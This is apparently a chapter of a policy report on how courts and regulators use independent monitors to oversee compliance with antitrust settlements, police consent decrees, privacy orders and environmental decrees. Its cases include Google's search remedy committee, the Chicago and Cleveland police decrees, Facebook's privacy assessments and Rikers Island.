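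Source-code access therefore helped the committee find that the documents were inadequate, but it didn't make Microsoft write them faster. The main consequence for Microsoft was longer supervision. Each extension also meant that competitors waiting to build products got useful documentation later than the court intended.

Apple openly resisted its monitor. In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. That October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review the company's antitrust policies and training. He charged $1,100 an hour, and his consulting firm added a 15 percent administrative fee. The first two weeks cost $138,432.

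Bromwich also asked to interview senior executives and board members soon after he started. Apple objected that some of them had nothing to do with e-books, and that the court had given it 90 days to revise its policies before he reviewed them. Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitoring and later to disqualify Bromwich. She refused in January 2014. An appeals court let him continue the next month, but interpreted his powers as allowing him to ask for documents and interviews only if they were relevant to whether Apple had suitable antitrust policies and training. In October 2015 the Justice Department told Cote that it saw no need to extend the monitoring, which then ended.

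Much of this dispute was about things the court could have settled before Bromwich sent his first email, such as his hourly rate, when interviews could begin and whom he could see. The 2025 rules for corporate monitors would have dealt with the rate and the budget in advance. They cover interviews in less detail, so a monitor and a company could still have the same argument about who is relevant.

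### The Google committee in 2026

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His final judgment of December 2025 requires the company to share some of its search data with approved competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. The Technical Committee has a larger role than most monitors because, besides investigating complaints, it advises on which competitors should qualify and how Google should protect users' privacy when sharing the data.

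Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. Tammy Savage, a former general manager at Microsoft, chairs the committee, and the other two are Gerry Campbell, who has long worked in search, and John Abowd, a professor at Cornell University (Drecksler, 2026, *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy*). The three members later chose Dirk Bergemann of Yale University and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, and Mehta approved both (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

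Members must not have worked for Google or its competitors within a set period, and they are entitled to see source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules, as PYMNTS reported. But the right to see something doesn't settle the terms, and negotiating them took a long time. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gives the dates:

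| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Mehta appoints the first three members |
| 30 March | The three have signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, and start work |
| 2 April | The plaintiffs pass on the committee's request to interview a Google expert on data security |
| 8 April | The committee sends Google its first invoices |
| 14 April | Google provides its first draft of an agreement on access to source code and algorithms |
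| 28 April | The committee confirms that it has received the money |
| 4 May | The source-code agreement is still in draft, and Google has not yet named the security expert to the plaintiffs |

So the three members spent their first ten weeks negotiating the terms on which they would work. Five months after the judgment, they still had no agreement on seeing the source code. The report comes from Google's opponents in the case, who have a reason to stress its delays, but it also records a prompt response. On 27 April the committee used its formal power to demand documents about Google's existing contracts, and Google delivered some of them four days later. A power to demand specific documents appears to work better than an informal request for help.

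Mehta had expected the committee to need about a year to set itself up. The plaintiffs agreed with him in April that competitors would probably not start receiving data before late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. The judgment lasts six years, so competitors may benefit from it for only about five.

The government also proposed renewable three-year terms for the members, while Google's lawyer argued for one year, according to PYMNTS. A short term gives a judge a chance to replace a weak member, but setting up takes a year, so a one-year member might leave just as the main work began. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, writes that Google reportedly haggled over the members' pay and suggested making their jobs part-time. His account of the haggling is second-hand, and a Google competitor helped fund his research on the case.

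Google pays for the committee, but the plaintiffs approve its annual budget and then send Google a copy. The plaintiffs also approve the hiring of staff, and Google gets notice when the committee wants to hire. This separates payment from control fairly well, though as of May the two sides were still discussing how much detail Google should get with each request for money. If Google can query every invoice, it can slow the committee down without refusing to pay.

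#### What Google can see

The parties also disagreed about Google's access to information that the committee receives from outsiders. Competitors give the committee confidential information when they complain about Google or apply for its data. Google wanted to receive all the outside material the committee had considered in making a recommendation, automatically and at the same time as the recommendation. The plaintiffs wanted Google to get only the material the committee had relied on for the important points.

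Mehta sided with the plaintiffs on this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May because he worried that competitors would hold back if they expected Google to read whatever they sent. Google can still ask for more and can object to any recommendation in court. Mehta also declined a request from Colorado and its allied states to keep competitors' business plans from Google unless he ordered otherwise. Google can ask for such a plan if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object.

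This is less fair to Google, which may miss mistakes in evidence it can't see, but it gives the committee better information. Small competitors depend on Google in other ways, and a committee that hears only from Google and the government will miss a lot. In June, Mehta said Google should get additional information about the committee itself and predicted that future disputes could be resolved quickly (May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*).

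#### Where members may work next

The judgment bars committee members and staff from working for Google or any of its competitors while they serve and for a year afterwards, unless the court allows it. "Competitor" includes companies that offer generative AI products in the United States. In August the parties proposed a list of companies that would definitely count as competitors. The list, in the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026), includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and SpaceXAI.

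The restriction is meant to stop committee members from favoring a company they hope will hire them, for example by going easy on Google or recommending terms that suit OpenAI. But it excludes many of the employers who most want people with these skills. An engineer who spends two years on the committee's staff gives up those employers for three years. The committee may therefore have to pay more, or hire more academics and people late in their careers. The parties tried to soften the rule by letting people ask permission for work unrelated to search, search advertising or generative AI.

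The staff wanted protection from lawsuits too. The judgment protects the committee's members from being forced to testify about the case, but it doesn't mention staff. The parties agreed in August to ask Mehta to extend the protection to them, except for wilful misconduct. They were still reviewing the committee's proposal on indemnity, which covers who pays if someone sues a member or employee over the work. Few people would take a job checking on one of the world's richest companies if they might have to pay for their own defence.

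The committee's job may still change, because Google has appealed and so have the government and states, which want tougher terms on Google's payments to Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*).

### Expensive monitors and long appointments

Critics of monitoring say that it costs too much and that monitors have a reason to prolong it. *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021), an editorial in Police Magazine, called monitoring a growing industry. It quoted Anne Kirkpatrick, a former Oakland police chief, who said that the city's monitor had a contract worth a million dollars a year and asked, "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" The editorial also cited Los Angeles, which reportedly spent more than $10 million a year on its reforms and monitor, under a decree that the city expected to last five years but that lasted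 twelve.

The $10 million covers the reforms as well as the monitor, so it is a poor guide to the monitor's cost. The city would have had to pay for training and computers even if it had reformed its police without a decree. Oakland's figure is easier to interpret. The city spent about $1 million a year on lawyers and monitoring, according to an estimate in KTVU's *Will OPD oversight last one more year?* At that rate, 23 years of oversight cost about $23 million, instead of the $5 million that the planned five years would have cost.

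Kirkpatrick is right about the incentive, since a monitor who charges by the hour or the year earns more if the police fail. It's harder to show that this influences monitors, because a department that really is failing also needs a longer decree. KTVU reports that Oakland's department repeatedly made progress and then slipped back. The judge also decides when oversight ends. The month before the final hearing, Oakland's monitor, Robert Warshaw, noted that in the first three months of 2026 the police had finished 83 percent of their most serious internal investigations on time, against a target of 85 percent. The judge ended the oversight anyway (KTVU, *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years*). Still, that came after 23 years, and a judge who relies on a monitor's reports may find it hard to tell whether the monitor gave a failing grade honestly or out of self-interest.

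The 2021 rules would reduce this problem but not remove it. Under an annual cap of $1 million, a monitor can still earn $10 million over ten years but only $5 million over five. To change that, the cap would have to fall as the years pass or as the city complies. Gupta suggested tying it to progress but left this to each decree. Lowering the cap as the city complies makes sense because there is less left to check, but the monitor would then lose money by reporting progress, which is the incentive Kirkpatrick complained about.

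A single flat fee for the whole job would reward finishing early. It would also reward a monitor for skipping site visits and declaring success, much as a guaranteed fee might have done in Gujarat without the back-checks. **There is no way of paying a monitor that makes checking the work unnecessary.**

The limit of one lead role at a time has a similar drawback, because a lead monitor with only one such job has more to lose when it ends. But the limit also stops people from building a career out of several decrees at once and gives each city its lead monitor's full attention. The fixed terms are probably the most useful of the 2021 changes, because they make a judge consider every few years whether the monitor is worth the money. However, a new monitor needs months to learn the department, so a judge may reappoint a mediocre incumbent to avoid starting again.

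Spending too little is also a risk. In Ferguson, Missouri, which has been under a police reform consent decree since 2016, the city council cut funding for the decree during a financial crisis, according to KCUR's *Ferguson lays out road map to ending consent decree* (2026). A tight budget saves taxpayers money, but it also suits a city that wants fewer audits. Whoever sets the cap has to know what a proper check costs, and the city shouldn't be able to lower the cap on its own.

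The Police Magazine editorial proposed a more radical change, replacing independent monitors with Justice Department lawyers on government salaries. That would almost certainly be cheaper, and government lawyers don't earn more when a decree lasts longer. But the department is also the party that sued, so a city could reasonably doubt its neutrality. The lawyers also take instructions from whoever runs the department. When the department turned against police decrees in 2025, it could have reassigned those lawyers and left the judge with nobody to report on the police.

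## Periodic reports and how a stage is judged complete

Monitors give the judge most of their findings in reports filed at fixed intervals. Chicago's reports are a useful example because the public can read the monitor's plans and findings and the city's objections. The Illinois attorney general sued Chicago in August 2017 over civil rights abuses by its police, and a consent decree took effect on 1 March 2019. The same day, the court appointed Maggie Hickey, a lawyer, to lead the monitoring team, which reports twice a year.

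### One reporting cycle

The cycle begins with the monitoring plan. The decree has almost 800 paragraphs, and more than 100 of them set deadlines in the first year, so Hickey's team couldn't check everything at once. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Monitoring Plan for Year One* (2019) gave priority to those deadlines and to basic policies on which later training would depend, and it listed the records and measures the team would use for each deadline. The team's *Monitoring Plan for Year Two* (2020) added 287 paragraphs to the first 230, and the team let a coalition of community groups comment on a draft. By then the city had missed 89 of its 124 first-year deadlines, and the plan listed those 89 again.

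The monitor then settles how to check each requirement. Hickey's team must send the city and the attorney general its proposed method 45 days before it starts a review or audit, so they can argue about what counts as proof before anyone knows the result. Puerto Rico's police monitor had to give 90 days' notice. *Plan and Methodology for Compliance Review and Outcome Assessment* (Claudio, 2018) also set aside three months for joint field visits with the two sides, to check that the records the monitor meant to use existed and were reliable, and to work out sampling methods and pass marks. If a requirement could not be measured, the government would have to write a plan to correct that.

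Next the team asks for evidence, such as policies, training records and incident reports, and for access to staff. Chicago has the burden of proof, so it isn't considered compliant with a requirement until the monitor decides that it has supplied enough evidence, with enough time left to review it. Even good work doesn't count toward compliance in that report if the city documents it badly or late.

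The team also interviews officers and residents, rides along on patrol and sits in on training. Where it can, it compares two or more sources on the same event, so that the city can't pass just by filling in the right forms. It reads a sample of large sets of records. In Cleveland, whose police have been under a decree since 2015, seven experts read 631 sampled cases in early 2025 to assess searches and arrests.

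The monitor then sends a draft to both sides. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. The attorney general commented on the draft on 8 April 2026 and the city on 9 April. Hickey filed the report on 14 April with both sets of comments attached.

The city disputed many of the grades. Hickey's team wanted to see enough staff in the unit that checks which officers are eligible to handle mental health crises. The city replied that it had automated the check, so the unit needed few people. The team had also criticised a refresher course for emergency call-takers because it lacked role-play. The city said the team had already reviewed the course without objecting and had said that role-play belonged in a longer one. The city had an incentive to dispute its grades, but if its account is right, the team changed its standard after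 the city had tried to meet it.

Cleveland's monitors did more than print the objections. In a letter at the front of the Independent Monitoring Team's *17th Semiannual Report* (2025), they wrote that they had granted several upgrades and postponed some downgrades in response to the city's concerns, "in the interest of collaboration". A monitor should correct a grade if the city produces better evidence, but an upgrade given for the sake of good relations makes every other upgrade harder to trust. The report lists twenty upgrades, and the letter doesn't identify which ones followed the city's complaints.

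Report 13 came out three and a half months after the end of the period it covers and leaves out everything the city did in between. Hickey filed her next report on 13 October 2026, covering the period to 30 June. By then Larry Snelling, who had led the police department during that period, had retired, on 15 July. Between reports, the decree generally bars the monitoring team from commenting publicly on anything that isn't already public.

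The judge, Rebecca Pallmeyer, also holds hearings at which she can question the parties. She heard from residents at an online hearing in September 2025, and in February 2026 she called the pace of reform too slow, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Department’s Compliance With Consent Decree ‘Too Slow’* (2026). The team can recommend that she punish the city, but had never done so by then.

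### Compliance levels

If the only grades were pass and fail, a department that had written a good policy and trained half its officers would look the same as one that had done nothing. Chicago's monitors therefore use three levels, which a requirement normally reaches in order:

- **Preliminary compliance** means that the city has written an acceptable policy.
- **Secondary compliance** means that it has trained its staff on the policy. For several courses the team has looked for 95 percent of officers to finish.
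- **Full compliance** means that officers follow the policy in their daily work and supervisors correct them when they don't.

For requirements that don't involve a policy or a course, the monitors ask whether the city has provided the resources, explained the change to the people who need to know, and carried it out.

Once the city reaches full compliance, it must maintain it for one year in hiring, training and officer wellness, and for two years in the other areas, including the use of force. The judge can count that time from the date the monitor reported full compliance, so the city doesn't lose months waiting for a ruling.

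The original decree has 552 paragraphs that the team can check. The figures in this table come from the Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 12* and Report 13, and from Hecke (2026), *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements*.

| Paragraphs at this level or higher | 30 June 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
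| Preliminary | 518 | 536 | 546 |
| Secondary | 365 | 395 | 428 |
| Full | 128 | 146 | 188 |

The city has written nearly all of its policies but has reached full compliance with about a third of the paragraphs. It brought 42 more into full compliance in the first half of 2026, its best result at any of the three levels. At that pace it would need more than four years to reach full compliance with the other 364, and it would then have to sustain it. The estimate is rough because some paragraphs require far more work than others, and the city may have done the easier ones first.

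News outlets drew different headlines from the October report. Hecke's, on the local site CWB Chicago, gave preliminary compliance with 99 percent of the requirements, while WTTW News' was *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026). Both are correct, but they use different levels of compliance and count different paragraphs, because the parties later added a section on street stops that brought the total under review to 609. The city has done worse on the new section, with only 5 of its first 57 paragraphs in full compliance at the end of 2025. At the end of June, the city was in full compliance with 32 percent of all 609 paragraphs, secondary compliance with 41 percent and preliminary compliance with 25 percent, and had reached no level of compliance with 1 percent.

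A policy can also raise a grade before anyone has tested it. Hickey's team counted new rules on police shootings and deaths among the main achievements of early 2026, but the rules took effect only on 30 June, the last day of the period. In November, reform groups accused the police of refusing to let an outside agency investigate deaths that officers cause, and planned to ask Pallmeyer to enforce the decree, according to WTTW News' *CPD's Refusal to Allow Outside Agency to Investigate Deaths Caused by Officers* (2026). The October report was right about the new rules, but it couldn't show whether officers would follow them.

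#### Cleveland's scale

Cleveland's monitors gave each paragraph one of four grades in 2025. The lowest two were non-compliance and partial compliance. Operational compliance meant a reform was working, but not yet for long enough or in enough cases to prove it would last. General compliance meant the city had proved the reform would last.

The team has since adopted a longer scale, which Signal Cleveland described in early 2026. The new scale divides partial compliance into three grades and adds a top grade, substantial and effective compliance. A paragraph gets that grade after two years in general compliance, which was the top grade on the old scale. Someone comparing a 2025 grade of general compliance with a 2026 one could easily miss this change.

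In June 2025 the city had general compliance on only one of its use-of-force paragraphs, yet in February 2026 the monitors gave its force policies the top grade. They can't have relied on their earlier grades alone to apply the two-year rule. Presumably they counted the two years of cases they had just reviewed, from 2023 and 2024. That would be a reasonable way to measure two years of good conduct, and probably better than adding up old grades, which the monitors had described as informal.

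By early 2026 the team had given the top grade to 31 percent of the paragraphs in its new in-depth assessments and general compliance to another 49 percent. These assessments covered force, searches, crisis response, and staffing and training, but not yet officer discipline or community policing. The city had no grade above partial compliance on community policing in June 2025. The combined 80 percent is therefore a poor guide to compliance with the whole decree. The judge has since kept the decree in place until at least October 2028, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Judge rules federal oversight of Cleveland must continue for two more years*.

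### What a sample can settle

Suppose a decree requires a police department to complete 95 percent of its stop reports correctly. A monitor reads 100 reports, picked at random from many thousands, and finds that 93 are correct. Has the department failed?

The monitor can't tell from a score of 93 out of 100 whether the department meets the decree's 95 percent requirement. If the true rate is exactly 95 percent, the department will still score 93 or lower about 23 percent of the time, because of which reports the monitor happened to pick. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. (This 95 percent is unrelated to the decree's.) For 93 out of 100, the interval runs from about 86 to 97 percent, so the department could be well short of the requirement or above it.

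A larger sample narrows the range. To settle the question at this level of confidence, the score has to differ from 95 percent by more than

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of reports in the sample. That is 4.3 percentage points for 100 reports but only 1.4 for 1,000. The table shows what each sample would allow the monitor to conclude.

| Reports read | Department falls short | Unsettled | Department complies |
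|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 correct or fewer | 91 to 99 | 100 |
| 500 | 465 or fewer | 466 to 484 | 485 or more |
| 1,000 | 936 or fewer | 937 to 963 | 964 or more |

If the monitor reads 1,000 reports and 930 are correct, the interval runs from about 91 to 94 percent, and the department has fallen short. Reading ten times as many reports costs nearly ten times as much but only narrows the interval to about a third of its width.

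The monitor could instead pass any department that scores at least 95 out of 100. This rule is simple, but a department with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would fail 38 percent of the time, and one at 93 percent would pass 29 percent of the time. Under a strict reading of the burden of proof, a department with 100 reports would have to get every one right to prove that it complies.

The parties should choose between these rules before the monitor draws the sample, because afterwards each side will favour whichever rule gives the result it wants. They could also agree to sample in two steps, in which the monitor starts with 100 reports and reads several hundred more only if the score falls in the unsettled range. This test needs slightly wider margins, because a second look makes a pass or failure by chance more likely.

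All of this assumes the monitor picks the reports at random. If the department picks them, a bigger sample won't help. Errors may also cluster, for instance because one sergeant approves whatever he receives, and 100 reports from a few districts would then contain less information than the formula assumes. Reviewers may disagree about whether a report is correct, so the monitor needs to have two of them read some of the files.

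Where there are only a few dozen cases, the monitor can read them all and avoid sampling error, but measuring speed still can't settle whether a delay was needed to protect quality. KTVU reported that when Oakland's police narrowly missed their target for finishing serious internal investigations on time, the police chief, James Beere, told the judge that many of the cases were complex shootings and that he hadn't wanted to sacrifice their quality to meet a deadline.

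### Facebook's clean assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments show how an outside reviewer can report accurately on the wrong thing. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme for 20 years and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

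In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. During that period, in December 2015, the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data from Facebook profiles. The data came from a personality quiz app that had collected information on people who took the quiz and on their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app's developer might have improperly shared the data of up to 87 million people.

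PwC had tested the privacy programme as Facebook's managers described it and based its opinion on their written statement of the controls. If a control required app developers to accept Facebook's rules on data, an assessor could confirm that developers had done so, but this wouldn't show whether they obeyed the rules or what Facebook did when they broke them.

In its 2019 complaint against Facebook, the US government alleged that this was where the programme had failed. It said that Facebook didn't screen developers before giving them access to data, enforced its rules less strictly against apps that brought in more money, and never told the assessor about this difference in enforcement. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. If they are true, PwC could have followed its method correctly and still missed the problem, because the method relied on Facebook's description of its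 own practices.

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a new order, which a court approved in 2020. It changed the assessments in several ways:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- The FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one.
- The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.
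- Facebook must give the assessor and the FTC details of any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users, within 30 days of discovering it.

Facebook still pays the assessor, so the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors faced remains, although the FTC's power to remove the assessor should weaken it. Some evidence suggests that the new rules work better. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The agency was arguing for tougher restrictions at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problems, but the earlier assessments had reported far fewer of them.

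PwC's conclusion would have been easier to judge if the firm had listed what it tested and who defined each test. The list would also have shown the FTC that nobody had checked how Facebook treated developers who broke its rules.

### Publication and confidentiality

A published report lets outsiders check the monitor. Residents, for example, may know that officers are ignoring a policy the monitor has marked as complete. A lenient monitor therefore has to worry that someone will notice. Publication also puts pressure on the monitored party to keep its promises.

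The case for confidentiality is that people tell a monitor more if they don't expect it to be published. Publication could also expose trade secrets or harm employees' careers, and a detailed account of weak controls can help anyone who wants to get around them. A monitor who knows that a report will be public may soften it, or report the worst findings by phone instead.

The courts had to choose between these arguments in the case of HSBC. The bank had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts, and in 2012 it accepted a monitor as part of a deferred prosecution agreement. In January 2015 the monitor, Michael Cherkasky, completed a report of about 1,000 pages on the bank's efforts to improve. In a short public summary of the report, prosecutors told the court that HSBC had made progress but was moving too slowly. They later filed the full report under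 seal at the judge's request.

Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC customer with a complaint about his mortgage, asked the judge, John Gleeson, to release the monitor's report. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered that a redacted version be released. The bank and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that criminals could use the report to exploit HSBC's weaknesses, and that employees and foreign regulators would be less willing to cooperate with a monitor if they couldn't rely on confidentiality.

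The appeals court sided with them in July 2017, but for a different reason. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise how prosecutors carry out such an agreement. Gleeson didn't need the report for any decision of his own, so it wasn't a court document the public had a right to see. The court never had to decide whether secrecy improved the monitoring. That December the agreement expired and prosecutors moved to drop the charges, and the public had no way to compare that decision with the 1,000 pages of evidence.

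HSBC's objections were much stronger for details, such as employees' names and the exact gaps in its screening software, than for the overall grades, the method and the number of files the monitor tested. A monitor can put the sensitive details in a confidential annex and publish the rest, as long as the agreement requires this from the start. After the HSBC ruling, the public can't count on a judge to add that requirement later.

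Someone still has to decide what is sensitive, including when AI developers let outside reviewers publish. In its first assessment of Facebook, in 2013, PwC found little evidence that the company had checked how certain phone makers handled users' data, but *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that this finding was blacked out in the public version. If the monitored party wants to remove a passage, a judge or regulator should approve the cut, and the published text should state what kind of information is missing.

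## What happens when a stage is missed, and how an order ends

A monitor who finds that a party has missed a milestone can usually only report it. Someone else has to act on the report, and their options range from sending a warning letter to putting an outsider in charge.

| Step | What happens | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and cure | The party gets written notice of the breach and a set time to fix it | The enforcer, often after a monitor's report |
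| Dispute resolution | The two sides negotiate and, if that fails, ask the judge to decide | Either side |
| Stipulated penalties | The party owes an agreed sum for each day of delay | The enforcer, by demanding payment |
| Contempt | The judge finds that the party disobeyed a court order and tells it how to put that right | Usually the side that sued, though the judge can also act without a request |
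| Longer term | Monitoring continues past its planned end | The enforcer or both sides, with the judge's approval if it is a court order |
| Receiver | The judge puts an outsider in charge of part of the organisation | Usually the side that sued |

Few agreements use every step. For instance, police decrees rarely set daily penalties, and a prosecutor can seek to extend an agreement with a company but can't hold the company in contempt.

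The early steps make sense because most breaches are small. If a city files a training report two weeks late, a letter will probably produce it sooner than a court hearing would. But time to cure a breach also extends the deadline, so a deadline of 1 June with 60 days to cure works much like a deadline of 31 July.

Contempt requires much more proof. In *Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt*, a ruling on New York City's jails, Judge Laura Taylor Swain (2024) set out three conditions: the order must be clear and unambiguous, the evidence of the breach must be clear and convincing, and the party must have failed to make reasonably diligent efforts to comply. The breach doesn't have to be deliberate. This is civil contempt, which a judge may use to force compliance or compensate the victims but not to punish. Because the order must be clear, a vague milestone is hard to enforce through contempt.

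### When it is cheaper to pay

Suppose a company agrees to install a filter by 1 June. If it is late, it will owe $1,000 a day for the first 14 days, $2,500 a day for days 15 to 30, and $5,000 a day after that. It finishes 45 days late and owes $129,000:

| Days late | Number of days | Daily penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 14 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| 15–30 | 16 | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| 31–45 | 15 | $5,000 | $75,000 |

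Whether this is enough depends on what the company saves by waiting. If it saves $3,000 a day, it comes out ahead over the first 30 days, saving $90,000 and owing $54,000. From day 31, each extra day costs it $2,000 more than it saves, so it has a reason to finish. But it is still $6,000 ahead after 45 days and doesn't break even until day 48.

That assumes the enforcer always collects. If the company thinks it has only an even chance of having to pay, it will treat the top rate as $2,500 a day, which is less than it saves by delaying, so the penalty gives it no reason to finish. The savings from delay also vary widely, and an AI developer in a hurry to release a model might gain far more than $5,000 from each day it skips a safety step.

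Penalties are also weaker against a city, because taxpayers pay them and the managers responsible for the delay usually don't. New York paid $37.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year over claims against its jails department, according to Swain. These were damages rather than penalties for missed deadlines, but they show that a city can pay large sums for years without fixing the cause.

#### National Steel's gamble

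National Steel's plant near Detroit broke air pollution limits. In a 1981 consent decree, the company agreed to install pollution controls on one of its furnaces, starting construction by 31 August that year. It would owe $1,000 a day for missing an interim deadline, rising to $5,000 a day after 30 days, and $7,500 a day for missing a final deadline.

The company then proposed to leave the furnace as it was and cut emissions elsewhere in the plant, which it estimated would save $16 million in construction and $2 million a year in running costs. The decree allowed it to apply for this change, but an application would not delay the deadlines. National cancelled its equipment orders anyway. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it mixed signals for more than a year, and in March 1983 the agency rejected the plan, after an environmental group found errors in the pollution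 modelling.

The trial court found that National had knowingly gambled on getting approval, and ordered it to pay more than $5 million. On appeal, Judge Engel (1985), in *United States of America v. National Steel Corporation*, agreed that the company owed penalties, even though he thought both sides deserved plenty of blame. But the decree stopped the penalties 180 days after the final deadline for meeting the emission limits. The government argued that this cap didn't apply to late construction. Engel disagreed and sent the case back for a new calculation. At the trial court's rates, the cap would reduce the penalties to roughly $2.8 million.

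The penalty was probably too low to make National build on time. At $7,500 a day, a year's delay cost about $2.7 million. A company that put off spending $16 million and could earn 10 percent on the money would gain $1.6 million a year and save the $2 million in running costs. It would come out about $900,000 ahead each year, even before the cap. The decree also waived the penalties for late construction if the furnace met its emission limits on time, so a company that expected to get its alternative approved had little reason to worry about the construction dates.

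National eventually installed the equipment, because the trial court had ordered it to do so as well as to pay. The agreement should therefore state that paying a penalty doesn't remove the obligation to do the work. Judge Thomas Wiseman, who partly dissented, would have upheld the full $5 million because he thought penalties have to be large enough to offset what a company gains by refusing to comply.

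#### Krilich's wetland

Robert Krilich, a property developer near Chicago, learned that a penalty can keep growing during friendly negotiations. The government accused him of filling in wetlands without a permit. In a 1992 decree, he agreed to pay $185,000, create a 3.1-acre wetland and finish planting it by 15 May 1993. He would owe $2,500 for each day he was late.

The site turned out not to get enough water. In March 1993 Krilich's lawyer asked for more time under the decree's force majeure clause, and the EPA refused in writing. Krilich could have asked the court to overrule the agency, but he negotiated a new design with the EPA instead. The agency eventually approved the design, and he built the wetland. The government then asked for the penalties.

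In *United States v. Krilich*, Krilich argued that the government had in effect extended the deadline by working with him on a new plan. Judge Evans (1997) rejected this because the decree required changes to be in writing, and the government had consistently said in its letters that the dates stood. Krilich owed $1,257,500 for 503 days, nearly seven times the original fine.

This was hard on Krilich, especially since the agency may have added to the delay by taking a long time over his new plans. But if discussions could extend a deadline by accident, enforcers would have a reason to stop talking to anyone who was late. A party that may miss a deadline is safest if it keeps working on the problem and also gets a signed extension, or a ruling from the judge, before the date passes. In both cases the judges enforced what the parties had written, which helped National Steel because it had negotiated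 a cap and hurt Krilich because he had agreed that changes must be in writing.

### Rikers Island

The New York jails case went through almost every step except daily penalties. The Legal Aid Society sued on behalf of inmates over guards' use of excessive force in the city's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. The US government joined the case. The city settled in 2015 and agreed to pay for a monitor, Steve J. Martin, who had worked in corrections for decades.

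| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Swain approves the consent decree |
| August 2020 to November 2021 | She issues three further orders, all with the city's agreement |
| June 2022 | She approves an "Action Plan" that concentrates on basic problems |
| November 2023 | The detainees and the US government ask for a contempt finding and a receiver |
| November 2024 | She finds the city in contempt of 18 provisions |
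| May 2025 | She decides to appoint an outside manager |
| January 2026 | She appoints Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons |

Martin's first report, in 2016, found no outright non-compliance with any requirement, according to a commentary in CityLand (2016). But many deadlines hadn't arrived yet, so the report mostly measured plans and policies. In his later reports, Martin repeatedly found that the department wasn't following the new policy on force, investigating incidents on time or disciplining staff properly.

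The results were also poor. Guards used force 4,652 times in 2016 and 6,784 times in 2023, when the jails held fewer people, so the rate rose from 3.96 to 9.33 uses per 100 detainees. The city called the comparison misleading because the definition of force had changed, there were more cameras, and people were staying in jail longer. Swain answered that none of this explained why the department had failed to carry out the use-of-force policy it had promised.

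By then Martin's team had filed more than 50 reports and made over 700 recommendations. Swain usually responded to bad news by telling the parties to work out a new order together. That was reasonable at first, since she needed the department's staff to do the work, but each new order also gave the city new deadlines that it could miss. In August 2023 the city agreed to urgent measures due by the end of the year, and it still hadn't substantially carried them out when Swain ruled in November 2024.

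Swain didn't find contempt every time she was asked. In March 2023 she rejected a motion about how the jails tracked new arrivals, because the department had already adopted all of the monitor's recommendations on the subject. Later that year the department opened a special housing unit for people suspected of setting fires, without telling the monitor. An anonymous source told Martin's team the next day. Martin couldn't bring a case himself, but his team's urgent letter prompted Swain to order the department to explain itself, and she eventually found it in contempt. She lifted the finding because the department had closed the unit within 24 hours of opening it and had since taken the steps she required.

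The larger contempt motion took a year to decide, partly because the city asked for time for a new jails commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, to set out her plans. The city argued that she was committed to reform and that it had completed 52 other tasks. Swain accepted that Maginley-Liddie had improved relations with the monitor, but said that the court couldn't start over with every new commissioner. The 52 tasks didn't help the city's case because none concerned the 18 provisions in dispute.

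#### Choosing an outside manager

The two sides then proposed different remedies, which *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025) describes. (Mark Nunez was the first detainee named in the lawsuit.) The detainees and the US government wanted an independent receiver with broad powers over staffing, discipline and contracts. The city wanted to give Maginley-Liddie the additional title of compliance director. The mayor could no longer have removed her, but she would have continued to run the jails.

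When a party asks for a receiver, the judge mainly considers whether people face grave and immediate harm and whether milder measures have failed or would be futile. In prison cases, Congress also requires judges to choose the least intrusive remedy that will correct the violation. Swain turned down both a receiver with "sweeping powers" and the city's plan, as Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers* reported. She instead created a "remediation manager" who would work with the commissioner but answer only to the court. She appointed Deml on 27 January 2026, according to NEPM's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026).

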